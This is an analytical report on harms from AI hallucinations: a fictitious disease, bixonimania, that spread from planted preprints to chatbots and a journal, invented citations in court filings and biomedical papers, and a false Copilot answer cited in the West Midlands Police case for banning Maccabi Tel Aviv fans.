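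A weakness of this design is that the user's tone changes along with the sources. The first version begins "I don't think that's right" and the third "I have to strongly disagree". Sathyanathan and colleagues found that firmer wording alone makes models agree with false claims more often, so a difference between these versions could come from the tone instead of the sources. A user's insistence also differs from a web page that a search system fetches. A better test for bixonimania would put one invented disease in a blog post and a comparable one in a preprint.

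### From the preprint to a medical journal

In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024). They examined 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), the medical name for dark circles around the eyes, at a hospital in northern India. They wrote in their discussion that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". They cited the second preprint and added that further research on the mechanism was under way, although the preprint had only called for it.

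Banchhor and colleagues had found that patients with severe dark circles reported an average of 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. A disease caused by blue light suited their argument because it would help to explain the difference. But bixonimania supposedly turns the eyelids pink, while their table of colours contains only brown, brownish black and bluish grey cases.

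Smithsonian magazine infers from the citation that the dermatologists hadn't read the preprint. This is probably right, as the preprint's methods section describes the participants as made up. Osmanovic Thunström links such citations to scientists' growing reliance on AI tools, but there is no direct evidence that a chatbot suggested this one. The dermatologists could have found the preprint with an ordinary search. In that case, the falsehood reached the journal without any AI error, and the chatbots and the journal got it separately from the same planted source.

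After the citation, a search system could find bixonimania in a peer-reviewed paper by real doctors at a real hospital. Osmanovic Thunström says this made the models more likely to treat the disease as real. That would be amplification, but she gives no figures comparing the models' answers before and after the citation.

Cureus retracted the paper after sixteen months. According to its notice, *Retraction* (2026), the journal's staff lost confidence in the paper because it contained three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease". The dermatologists disagree with the decision. Eleven days after the retraction, the preprint server withdrew the trial by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) for "fabricated and non-authentic content". The trial had been online for 23 months. The server has since taken down the other preprint too.

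### Whether anyone was harmed

The reports of harm go beyond the evidence. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the false answers "a clear harm" but argues only that they could cause anxiety or inappropriate health decisions. It doesn't identify anyone who experienced either. According to the nursing article's headline, ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to thousands", but that number doesn't appear in Osmanovic Thunström's interview or Smithsonian's article.

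The error could plausibly harm a patient. According to the first preprint, doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, and most patients recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light. Someone with an eye infection who believed this might buy the glasses and put off seeing a doctor. But some chatbots also recommended seeing an ophthalmologist, who would probably have found the real problem. For a patient who followed that advice, the error might have led to nothing worse than an unnecessary appointment.

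The damage to the medical literature is better documented. For sixteen months a journal presented an invented disease as real, and the retraction removed a study of 250 actual patients from the accepted record. The editors also objected to two other references, so bixonimania was not the only reason for the retraction.

### What one invented word can show

If several chatbots and a peer-reviewed journal accept a made-up disease whose researchers thank Starfleet Academy, then the filters between a planted claim and its readers are unreliable. Osmanovic Thunström needed only one success to show this, but it can't establish how often such claims get through. Neither her interview nor Smithsonian's article gives the number of questions the team asked or the share of answers that left out the disease or doubted it.

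The experiment also lacked comparison terms. If the team had invented a second disease and published nothing about it, asking chatbots about it by name would have shown how often they describe a nonexistent disease simply because a user mentions it. This comparison matters less when users asked about symptoms, since chatbots would almost never bring up an unpublished name on their own. A third disease, described in a preprint without jokes, would have shown whether the warning signs made any difference. A controlled version with many invented terms could test both effects.

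Companies also replaced their models during the two years of the experiment. If a chatbot was more confident about bixonimania in 2025 than in April 2024, the reason could be the Cureus paper, a new model or a change in the search system.

Since Nature's report, several AI systems have begun to give corrected answers. This doesn't show that they have become better at recognising fakes, because a Wikipedia article on bixonimania and news stories about the hoax have now filled the data void. A chatbot that got the answer wrong in 2024 by repeating whatever its search found would now get it right by doing the same thing. To test current models properly, researchers would have to invent another disease and keep it out of the news until they had finished.

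## Invented references in court filings and scientific papers

The dermatologists who cited a made-up disease had probably not read the preprint they cited, and few of their readers would have noticed. A reference that gives an author, title, volume and page makes it look as if the writer found and read the source, so most readers don't look it up. Later writers may copy the reference from a paper or brief they trust, and each copy makes the source look better established.

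Reviewers often don't look references up either. *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), an article from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service, mentions earlier reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. Many of those errors are presumably slips, such as a wrong page number, and people made them long before chatbots existed. A patient reader can still find the source after a slip like that, which is impossible when the reference is invented.

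### Court filings since 2023

US lawyers argue largely from earlier decisions, so citing an invented case in effect means citing invented law. The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit in which two lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

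Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database of cases of invented references in court filings since April 2025. The database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Most people who filed invented material had no lawyer. Of the database's 1,492 US entries, 885 (59%) concerned people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved a lawyer, according to an October count by Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts 64% representing themselves and 18% involving a lawyer in a separate British list, which also includes suspected cases.

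These shares don't show that lawyers are more careful, because nobody knows how many filings each group wrote with AI. People who represent themselves often don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, and they can't search the commercial databases that would expose it, so lawyers have less excuse. Even so, US entries involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October.

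The overall number of cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

Better models are a plausible explanation for the decline, but progress has not been steady. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. The share fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The test doesn't cover the models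 of 2026, which may still have caused the decline.

Part of the decline may only reflect delays in adding cases to the database. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October and 2,334 about six weeks later. At most 117 of these 150 additions can date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 belong to earlier quarters, whose totals are still growing. The type of error may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. These are harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist.

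### From a lawyer's filing into a judge's order

In Georgia, Nimat Shahid asked a court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband should not have been allowed to notify her of the case by publishing a notice. The trial court refused. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the appeal court found that the trial court's order "relied upon non-existent case law". *Georgia court confronts lawyer's apparent use of AI* (Freed, 2025) traces two invented cases in the order to a filing by the husband's lawyer.

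The trial judge missed the invented cases and issued an order that relied on them. They came to light only when Shahid appealed. The husband's lawyer then cited more invented cases in the appeal, some to support a claim for legal fees. Legal AI Governance's *Shahid v. Esaam*, an entry in a list of such cases, counts 11 fabricated citations out of 15. In June 2025 the appeal court cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500. Nobody has identified the AI tool, and the main evidence that one was used is the invented cases themselves.

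The appeal court's decision left open whether Shahid should have won the first time. Real cases might have supported the same result, and the new hearing was meant to settle that. The invented cases certainly forced her to appeal and delayed her case.

*It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes what is apparently the first known ruling in which a judge sided with someone who seemed to rely on invented cases. Lawyers in many US courts draft orders for judges to sign, so a busy judge can easily sign a ruling that cites an invented case. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* notes that fake citations have come from prosecutors and judges as well as from private lawyers.

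### Counting what nobody caught

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes an invented case only if someone notices it, the court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. Charlotin states that the database does not track all fake citations, so any estimate of the total depends on the share it includes. If it includes half, the current count of 2,334 implies a total of about 4,700. If it includes a tenth, the total is about 23,000.

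Documented AI hallucinations are few compared with the number of lawsuits. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares the hallucinations documented at the time with roughly 40 million US cases since January 2023 and finds one per 41,000 cases. If people caught only a tenth of them, the rate would be one per 4,100 cases. But many of those 40 million cases probably never involved a legal brief, so the rate among filings that cite earlier decisions must be higher.

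The trend is also uncertain because we don't know what share of affected filings people catch. The quarterly count fell by 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026, but it would have fallen about as much if the number of affected filings had stayed constant and the share caught had dropped from 50% to 41%. That share might drop if, for example, judges stopped writing about an error they see every week. The steep rise in 2025 could likewise have come partly from opponents who had heard of *Mata* and started checking.

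To estimate the share of filings that cite invented cases, researchers would have to draw filings at random and look up every citation. The Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022, but this doesn't show how many cited an invented case. Their measurement is also sensitive to the detector's settings, since changing them made one AI detector flag anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints.

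### Audits of scientific papers

Researchers can check scientific references in bulk because public databases list most published papers. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published in *The Lancet* an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to CIDRAP, their software used each reference's identifier to look up its database record, then compared the record with the reference. When the two didn't match, the software searched four databases for the cited title. If none listed the title, the team counted the reference as fabricated; otherwise, the reference just had the wrong identifier.

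Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. Two years later it was one in 458, and among papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. They could not determine the cause in each case. Some of the fabrications may come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, in which case they would not be AI errors.

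Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method on 111 million references from four archives. They searched for each title in two large indexes and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and repaired titles that the software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers looked those up in Google Scholar.

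Some genuine references always fail such a search. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the share that failed before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the rise above it. If 1.0% of references failed before and 1.4% failed now, they would estimate that 0.4% were invented. By August 2025 the estimate was 0.21% for bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% for PubMed Central (journal articles), 0.39% for arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science preprints) and 1.91% for SSRN (social science and law). If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives took in 146,932 invented references in 2025.

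Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their results differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references there in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. A likely reason is that the *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes. An invented paper has no such identifier, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried another paper's identifier.

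Zhao and colleagues' method could instead overcount invented references if something other than AI has made references harder to match since 2022. However, they found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested AI help, which supports their interpretation. The true level in PubMed Central is probably between the two results. The trend is more certain, since both teams date the steepest rise to mid-2024.

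Smaller audits of conferences have reached similar conclusions. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the detection company GPTZero's findings in papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examines three language technology conferences, and *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers computing education research.

| Audit | Papers | Invented references | Trend |
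| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025 | 100, in 53 papers | One year only |
| Sakai and colleagues | All papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 and 2025 | At least one in each of nearly 300 papers | Half of the affected papers are from EMNLP 2025, the latest conference |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing education papers | 30, in 14 papers | At the SIGCSE symposium, 3 in 2025 and 17 in 2026 |

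### False alarms

An audit can also greatly overcount fabricated references. In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader's question, he repeated the audit and withdrew the result. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) now reports 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

The first version had read the references from PDF files. Extraction from a PDF often loses spaces and runs neighbouring text together, so genuine identifiers became strings that matched no database record. İlter later traced 731 of the 939 supposed phantoms to the papers' source files, and none of them was fabricated. The first version had also failed to extract any citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 real fabrications.

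False alarms are a general problem when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 references are invented. A checker that finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones produces 90 correct warnings and 999 false ones. Someone then has to check all 1,089 by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* reports a similar check of 464 suspicious references, which confirmed only 30.

The same problem affects automatic checks of legal filings. Liu and colleagues built a test by changing some of the citations in excerpts from genuine briefs. Their best system, which used GPT-5 and searched legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was only 55.0%. Together these figures imply that about three in five of its warnings were wrong, even though roughly a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. In real filings, where errors are rarer,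 a larger share of the warnings would be false.

Some fake references are built from parts of real papers. Nine of İlter's 13 combined a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and two of them included that work's correct identifier. A program that only checks whether the identifier exists would accept both.

### What happened at arXiv, conferences and journals

ArXiv's moderators screen submissions before they go online. They don't check reference lists systematically, but the share of references that are invented is 4.5 times as high in the manuscripts they reject as in the ones they accept. But they accept far more manuscripts than they reject, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references still get through. ArXiv is one of the few places where the detection rate is known. It is about 21%, so 1,000 invented references stopped there imply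 about 4,700 submitted.

Peer review doesn't remove many more. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Some of these may be real works that the search missed, which an author would have no reason to delete. At NeurIPS, each of the 53 affected papers had three to five reviewers.

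Journals have rarely corrected the papers. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected. Some publishers have acted on individual papers. *PLOS ONE*, for instance, retracted an article with 18 references that nobody could verify. Topaz and his colleagues want journals to run automatic checks before peer review, screen papers they have already published, and correct or retract those whose conclusions are affected.

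Courts have moved faster, perhaps because a judge can punish the person who filed the brief. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". It also discusses how commercial legal databases mark invented cases that appear in genuine court opinions, so that other lawyers don't rely on them.

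### Haber's case for targeting replication

In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, a 2026 article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, the legal scholar Eldar Haber argues that the main danger of invented references is replication. Once an invented case enters a law firm's collection of old briefs, or an invented study enters an academic database, professionals reuse it. With each reuse it looks more legitimate, until nobody can tell it from real knowledge. Haber thinks existing law fails to address this because it deals with single harms, large institutions or intentional misconduct.

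Haber proposes rules that would intervene at five stages. Prevention aims to avoid flawed output, containment to intercept it before anyone adopts it, control to manage its use in professional work, mitigation to correct decisions that relied on it, and resilience to prepare institutions for later risks. The proposal emphasizes stopping the spread of errors more than preventing them.

Whether that emphasis is right depends on how often people copy an invented reference. Suppose AI systems generate 100 new ones, and each reference, whether new or copied, leads to 0.1 further copies on average. The total is about 111, and a ban on all copying would remove only 11. If each leads to 0.9 copies, the total is 1,000, and halving the copying rate would cut it to about 180. Improving the models and checking new references makes more sense in the first case, while Haber's approach would help much more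 in the second.

No audit has measured this copying rate. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for nonexistent papers that other papers cite. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* quotes Topaz as saying that other papers already cite some of the fabrications. Both suggest that invented references are spreading, but neither proves that authors copied them from one another. Two authors who ask similar models about the same topic might independently get the same invented title. Researchers could use invented references to trace the spread more precisely.

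The evidence from courts is mixed for Haber. Opponents often catch invented cases. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which the opposing lawyer found six in the borrower's opening brief. The borrower's side cited more in later papers, 23 in all, and lost. Karabin (2025) cites a legal editor's view that, until *Shahid*, lawyers and judges had caught such errors before they did real harm. But the cases that were caught don't show how many went unnoticed, and the safeguard is probably weakest when neither side has a lawyer.

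*Shahid* does support Haber in a different way. The two invented cases spread only from a filing to an order, but that order decided a motion. A rule aimed at replication could therefore be worthwhile even if copying is rare, if it focuses on the few places where a copy gains authority, such as court orders, clinical guidelines and review articles. Review articles are a good candidate because others draw on them heavily, and the *Lancet* audit found that their fabrication rate was 57% higher than other papers'.

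Haber's premise that errors become more frequent as models improve, for which he cites press reports from 2025, looks weaker than it did. The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 fits this premise, but Charlotin's falling counts are evidence against it, and the best models now make far fewer factual errors than those of a year ago. Haber's argument that better writing makes the remaining errors harder to notice is stronger.

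### Costs on record and costs that people suspect

The documented harms fall mostly on the people who filed the references and on those who had to deal with them. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. That amount is exceptional; Vaquill AI found a dollar amount in only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 entries. Being caught doesn't always stop people. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who, after being told that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised not to do it again and then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. The state's supreme court later sanctioned him.

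Opponents and clerks also lose time looking for cases that don't exist. Judges quoted by Liu and colleagues have called this an "enormous waste of judicial resources", but nobody has added up the hours. This is the clearest harm by the counterfactual standard, because nobody would have searched for the case if it hadn't been invented.

It is harder to show that fabricated references have led to wrong decisions. Topaz's audit doesn't identify a guideline that an invented study changed. He says the fabricated references directly affect patients, because doctors rely on guidelines and guidelines rely on papers. That could happen, but the audit found only one or two fabricated references in 91% of the affected papers, and the papers it covered had about 39 checked references on average. Most conclusions would probably hold without the fabricated ones. The risk is greater for a paper like the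 one on a surgical technique, where 18 of 30 references were fake.

No one has measured the effect on trust either. In a commentary on the audit, two physicians discussed it in the context of declining public trust in science, but that decline has many possible causes. Exaggerated reports could also do damage. Anyone who believed İlter's first figure would have thought that one in six references in those surveys did not exist, and might have dismissed a literature in which more than 99% of the references were real.

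## The Birmingham football fan ban: a police force relies on a false AI answer

In October 2025, a council safety group in Birmingham decided to bar fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a Europa League match at Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force later justified this advice in a report that mentioned a match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, had made up that match. Nobody had an incentive to expose the error similar to that of the opposing side in a lawsuit, which gains by exposing an invented case.

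There are two main official accounts of the ban. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) contains the preliminary findings that Cooke, the head of the police inspectorate, gave the Home Secretary on 14 January. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026), a report by MPs, followed on 22 February. Both conclude that the police exaggerated the danger from Maccabi fans, but neither establishes how much the AI errors contributed to the ban.

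### How the police came to recommend a ban

The police had good reason to consider the match risky. They expected protests over the war in Gaza, and they had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. Fans of the Polish club Legia Warsaw had also caused serious disorder on a visit in 2023. Even so, the force at first planned for Maccabi fans to attend.

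On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. Craig Guildford (2026), the chief constable at the time, later told the MPs in a letter that the manager had emailed the answer the same day to the silver commander, the officer who plans the tactics for an event, and that the commander had noted it in his plan. Guildford said the manager also presented it on 17 September at a meeting for the gold commander, who has overall charge.

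The force changed its mind about away fans after 1 October, when a chief inspector spoke by video to the Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. There was serious violence around that match. According to the Dutch authorities, some Maccabi fans caused disorder, and some local people responded with violent antisemitic attacks. The call was not recorded, and the chief inspector threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email on 9 October, so nobody can now establish exactly what the Dutch officers told him.

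The police had no formal power to make the decision, because Birmingham City Council issues the safety certificate for a match. A safety advisory group that includes the police, the club and councillors advises on the certificate's conditions.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7 October 2025 | The police brief the safety group orally |
| 8 October | The gold commander recommends that the group review the attendance of away fans |
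| 9 October | The group's chair asks the police for a "slightly more clear rationale" |
| 10 October | The gold commander replies with a letter that exaggerates the Maccabi fans' part in the Amsterdam violence |
| 16 October | After another oral briefing, the group decides on the ban |
| 24 October | The group reconsiders the ban, using a written police report that includes the invented match |
| 6 November | Aston Villa play Maccabi without away fans |

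### Two denials and a correction

The invented match came to light partly because someone leaked the written report. The Sunday Times obtained a copy and questioned the Dutch police, who disputed much of what it said about Amsterdam. On 1 December Lord Mann, the Government's adviser on antisemitism, told the MPs that the West Ham match had never taken place.

Guildford gave evidence later that day. In the House of Commons transcript, he admits that the reference to West Ham was wrong and attributes it to "some social media scraping". When an MP suggested that the police had done an AI search, he answered, "No, not at all." On 6 January he told the MPs instead that an officer had found nothing about the match in the system football officers normally use for reports on past games, so "they basically Googled" it. "We do not use AI," he said, in remarks quoted by the news site JOE.

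Guildford had also told the inspectors that the force had not used AI for the report. But another interviewee attributed the match to a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford says he learned of the search on 9 January. Three days later he wrote to the MPs to correct his evidence and apologise.

The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not misled it on purpose, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and he had had five weeks to find out since the first question about AI. The false explanation lasted six weeks after the police had admitted the error itself. An officer who repeats a colleague's statement usually cannot tell that it came from a chatbot unless the colleague says so.

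### Whether the false answer caused the ban

The written report can't have caused the decision of 16 October, because the police wrote it a week later. But senior officers had known of the invented match since September, so it could have influenced them before the decision. In Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Karen Bradley, the MP who chairs the Committee, calls it one of the reasons given for the ban. The dates don't support the idea that it changed the officers' minds, because they went on planning for away fans after both 5 and 17 September. The report's sentence about the match also gives only the date and competition, and doesn't mention any trouble.

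The claims about Amsterdam matter more because, according to the Committee, the police view of the violence there was the "tipping point" for the recommendation. Confidential evidence indicates that some of the key claims about that violence came from a Copilot query. The Committee also found that the letter of 10 October contained information gathered partly through an AI search. Cooke had tied only the West Ham match to Copilot, but his letter came more than five weeks before the Committee's findings.

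There are several ways to read this evidence.

AI may have made no difference to the ban. Cooke reviewed recordings of the oral briefings and found that the one on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies. The silver commander's briefing on 7 October was not materially inaccurate either, though a colleague got the number of burnt flags wrong. On 20 October, before the written report existed, the Government listed the police's other grounds as protests, wider disorder, earlier Maccabi matches and the effect on the community (Hansard, 2025). By 8 October, two days before the letter, the national football policing unit was telling the Home Office that the group's "working assumption" was that there would be no away fans.

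AI-generated claims may also have helped persuade the group. Its chair had asked for a better rationale because there had been "challenge" to the proposal, and the letter provided one. Six days later the group agreed to the ban. The officers didn't repeat the false claims aloud, but the chair already had them in writing, so they could still have had an effect. However, neither investigation shows that the letter changed anyone's vote or view.

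The errors may have influenced the police commanders who recommended the ban. Cooke writes that the inaccuracies in the letter and the later report would "of course" have been in their minds at the time. This is an inference, and it covers all the inaccuracies, not only those that came from AI.

AI errors may have helped keep the ban in place. The chair described the meeting of 24 October as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" and said the group would rely on the written report. The group could have reversed its decision that day, and the material it had included the invented match and other false claims. Bradley told the Commons that Maccabi did not take up its tickets, so a reversal might not have brought the fans to Birmingham, unless the club stayed away because of the ban.

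The police would most likely have recommended the ban without Copilot. Their position changed after the call with the Dutch commanders, who confirm saying that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. That remark weighed heavily with the force, but the commanders say they meant the violence on both sides. The group would probably still have agreed to the ban, since Cooke thinks the police made their case so forcefully that the group had "little or no option".

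The date of the Copilot query about Amsterdam could change this assessment. A false answer obtained before 8 October may have helped to form the recommendation, but one obtained on 9 or 10 October to answer the chair's request could only have supported a recommendation that already existed. Guildford's letter gives a date only for the search about Maccabi's last UK match.

David Reed, an MP, told the Commons that to his knowledge this was the first time a public body had used an AI hallucination to make a decision. The evidence that a hallucination was used in the decision is weaker here than in the Georgia divorce case, where the text of a court order issued months earlier relied on invented precedents.

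### Which of the errors came from AI

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report. Only one of them certainly came from AI.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found | Evidence that AI was the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match | Shown: the police admit it came from Copilot |
| 5,000 Dutch officers policed the Ajax match | The Dutch police gave a figure of 1,200 | None: Guildford called it an officer's "professional assumption" |
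| More than 200 fans had links to the Israeli army | The police merged several sources and stated the result as fact | Possible |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, not the areas where Muslims live | Possible |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags | None specific to this claim |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There is one report of an assault on a driver | Possible |
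| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal | Possible |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss | None specific to this claim |

The four claims marked "possible" come from a question an MP asked Guildford on 1 December. The Committee cites this exchange as an example of senior officers repeating information from Copilot, but it doesn't specify which of the four claims it means. The claims about the river and about Muslim communities are the most likely candidates, because they also resemble statements in the letter of 10 October that the Committee discusses when it mentions the AI search.

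People could have made these mistakes without AI. Lord Mann thought the figure of 500 to 600 came from adding 400 Israeli fans in a casino to a separate group of 50 to 70 who had clashed with taxi drivers. That gives at most 470, so it can't be the whole explanation, but it is easy to imagine someone confusing the two groups. Guildford attributed the claims about the river, the flags and the taxi drivers to the Dutch commanders. His word is weak evidence, since he was wrong about the source of the West Ham match and the Dutch police deny the account.

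The figure of 5,000 officers has two competing explanations, neither of which involves AI. Guildford said the silver commander had assumed it based on how many officers several days of policing would need. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors they had mentioned 5,000 in the call, but as the number of officers deployed in Paris for an Israeli national team match.

### Confirmation bias

The inspectorate and the MPs agree that confirmation bias affected the police. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits what one already believes, and to give too little weight to other evidence. Unlike automation bias, it can occur whether or not the source is a machine. The Birmingham officers may have welcomed Copilot's answers because they fit what the officers already believed, whatever the officers thought of AI.

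The best evidence for confirmation bias is that the police had more accurate information in their own files. Official Dutch reports, which the force had assessed during its planning, recorded that the person in the canal was a Maccabi supporter and that pro-Palestinian protesters had apparently thrown him in. The police report instead described Maccabi supporters as the attackers. The Dutch reports also support the account of a single injured officer.

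Every error on Cooke's list also exaggerates either the violence in Amsterdam or the danger posed by the Maccabi fans, except the West Ham match, which doesn't make anyone look better or worse. Random errors would have understated the danger about as often. Cooke lists only some of the inaccuracies he found, but he and the MPs describe the same slant in the material as a whole.

The police also asked few people who might have disagreed. They spoke to the Dutch police but apparently not to forces in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. They didn't consult Birmingham's Jewish community until after they had recommended the ban, even though the representative of the Community Security Trust, a national Jewish security charity, had told them he did not speak for that community. Meanwhile, they were hearing from many local people who opposed the match.

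A less charitable explanation is that officers looked for material to justify a decision they had already made. Lord Mann agreed when an MP asked whether the facts had "slightly changed to fit the decision". The Committee came close to this view when it wrote that the police had selected evidence partially to justify the ban, but it found no sign of a conspiracy. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism, political interference or malign intent had influenced individual officers. The Committee was less sure that there had been no political interference, because councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the safety group.

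Asking a chatbot can make either problem worse. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that loaded questions draw more false answers. An officer who asked Copilot for examples of Maccabi fans attacking Muslims would therefore be more likely to get a false answer than one who asked what had happened in Amsterdam. Nobody can tell whether this happened without the wording of the query.

### An unauthorised tool and the checks that missed it

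According to Bradley, the force was considering using AI at the time but had not authorised it. This left the intelligence manager without agreed rules for checking an answer from Copilot. The lack of authorisation may also have discouraged people from mentioning where the answer came from, which would help explain why the chief constable was the last to know.

The first warning sign was that a search of the police system found nothing, though a match in London two years earlier should have left a police report there. Bradley pointed out that a phone call to the Metropolitan Police, which covers London, would have exposed the error. Guildford told the MPs that his officers hadn't called because the West Ham match was "irrelevant", but in that case it should not have been in the force's report.

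Nearly seven weeks passed between the search and the written report. In that time, the claim about the match went from a chatbot's answer into an email, a tactical plan, a briefing for commanders and a report to an outside body. Each document gave the claim more weight, though it was no better supported than before.

The force has an intelligence structure that should validate such material. Cooke found that some of the information in the report had bypassed it, and that the bronze commander for intelligence, who runs that part of an operation, did not help prepare the report. Proper validation would probably have caught some of the exaggerations about Amsterdam, because the official Dutch reports were available. It was less likely to catch the West Ham match, because the intelligence manager, one of the staff who were supposed to find errors, ran the Copilot search. A rule that every factual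 claim must name its original source would have been a better safeguard, because a colleague who saw "Copilot" listed as the source might have checked the claim.

The safety group was the last check before the council acted. The Committee criticises the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. The police had sent more representatives to its meetings than usual, and more senior ones. Aston Villa said it was happy to host away fans, but the club had no intelligence of its own to challenge the police account.

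The chair did question the police twice, on 9 October and again before the meeting of 24 October, the second time asking for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The force, which had made the recommendation, answered with more claims, some of them false. The Committee concludes that the process allowed the police to "further harden their evidence". Asking the force for more detail was a poor way to test its claims. The group could have asked the Dutch police directly or read the published accounts of the violence.

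Changes since then address parts of this problem. BBC News' *Force to 'work tirelessly' to rebuild trust* reports that the force's new leadership blocked staff access to Copilot until further notice. Officers who use Google instead may well still find an AI Overview at the top of the page. The Government has said it will explore stronger guidance for safety groups, according to a summary of the Home Affairs Committee's *4th Special Report* (2026). The MPs had asked it to consider how much challenge these groups should be able to provide, and whether they need a way to refer unusually sensitive decisions to a higher level.

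### Harm from the ban and harm from the false account

The ban harmed the fans it excluded. The Culture, Media and Sport Committee (2025) pointed out to Guildford the day after the decision that some of them lived in the UK. The ban also hurt many Jewish people who had no plans to attend. The Community Security Trust's representative had warned the police that a ban would feel like an attack on the Jewish community, whether or not its members supported Maccabi, especially so soon after the terrorist attack on a Manchester synagogue on 2 October.

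The same ban would have caused these harms even if it had been based on accurate evidence. If the police would have recommended the ban anyway, AI errors did not cause the harms. The force did separate damage by failing to consult local Jewish people. It then made this worse by telling the safety group that Jewish community groups had raised concerns about the match, and by telling the MPs that local Jewish representatives supported the ban. As far as is known, officers made those mistakes without help from AI.

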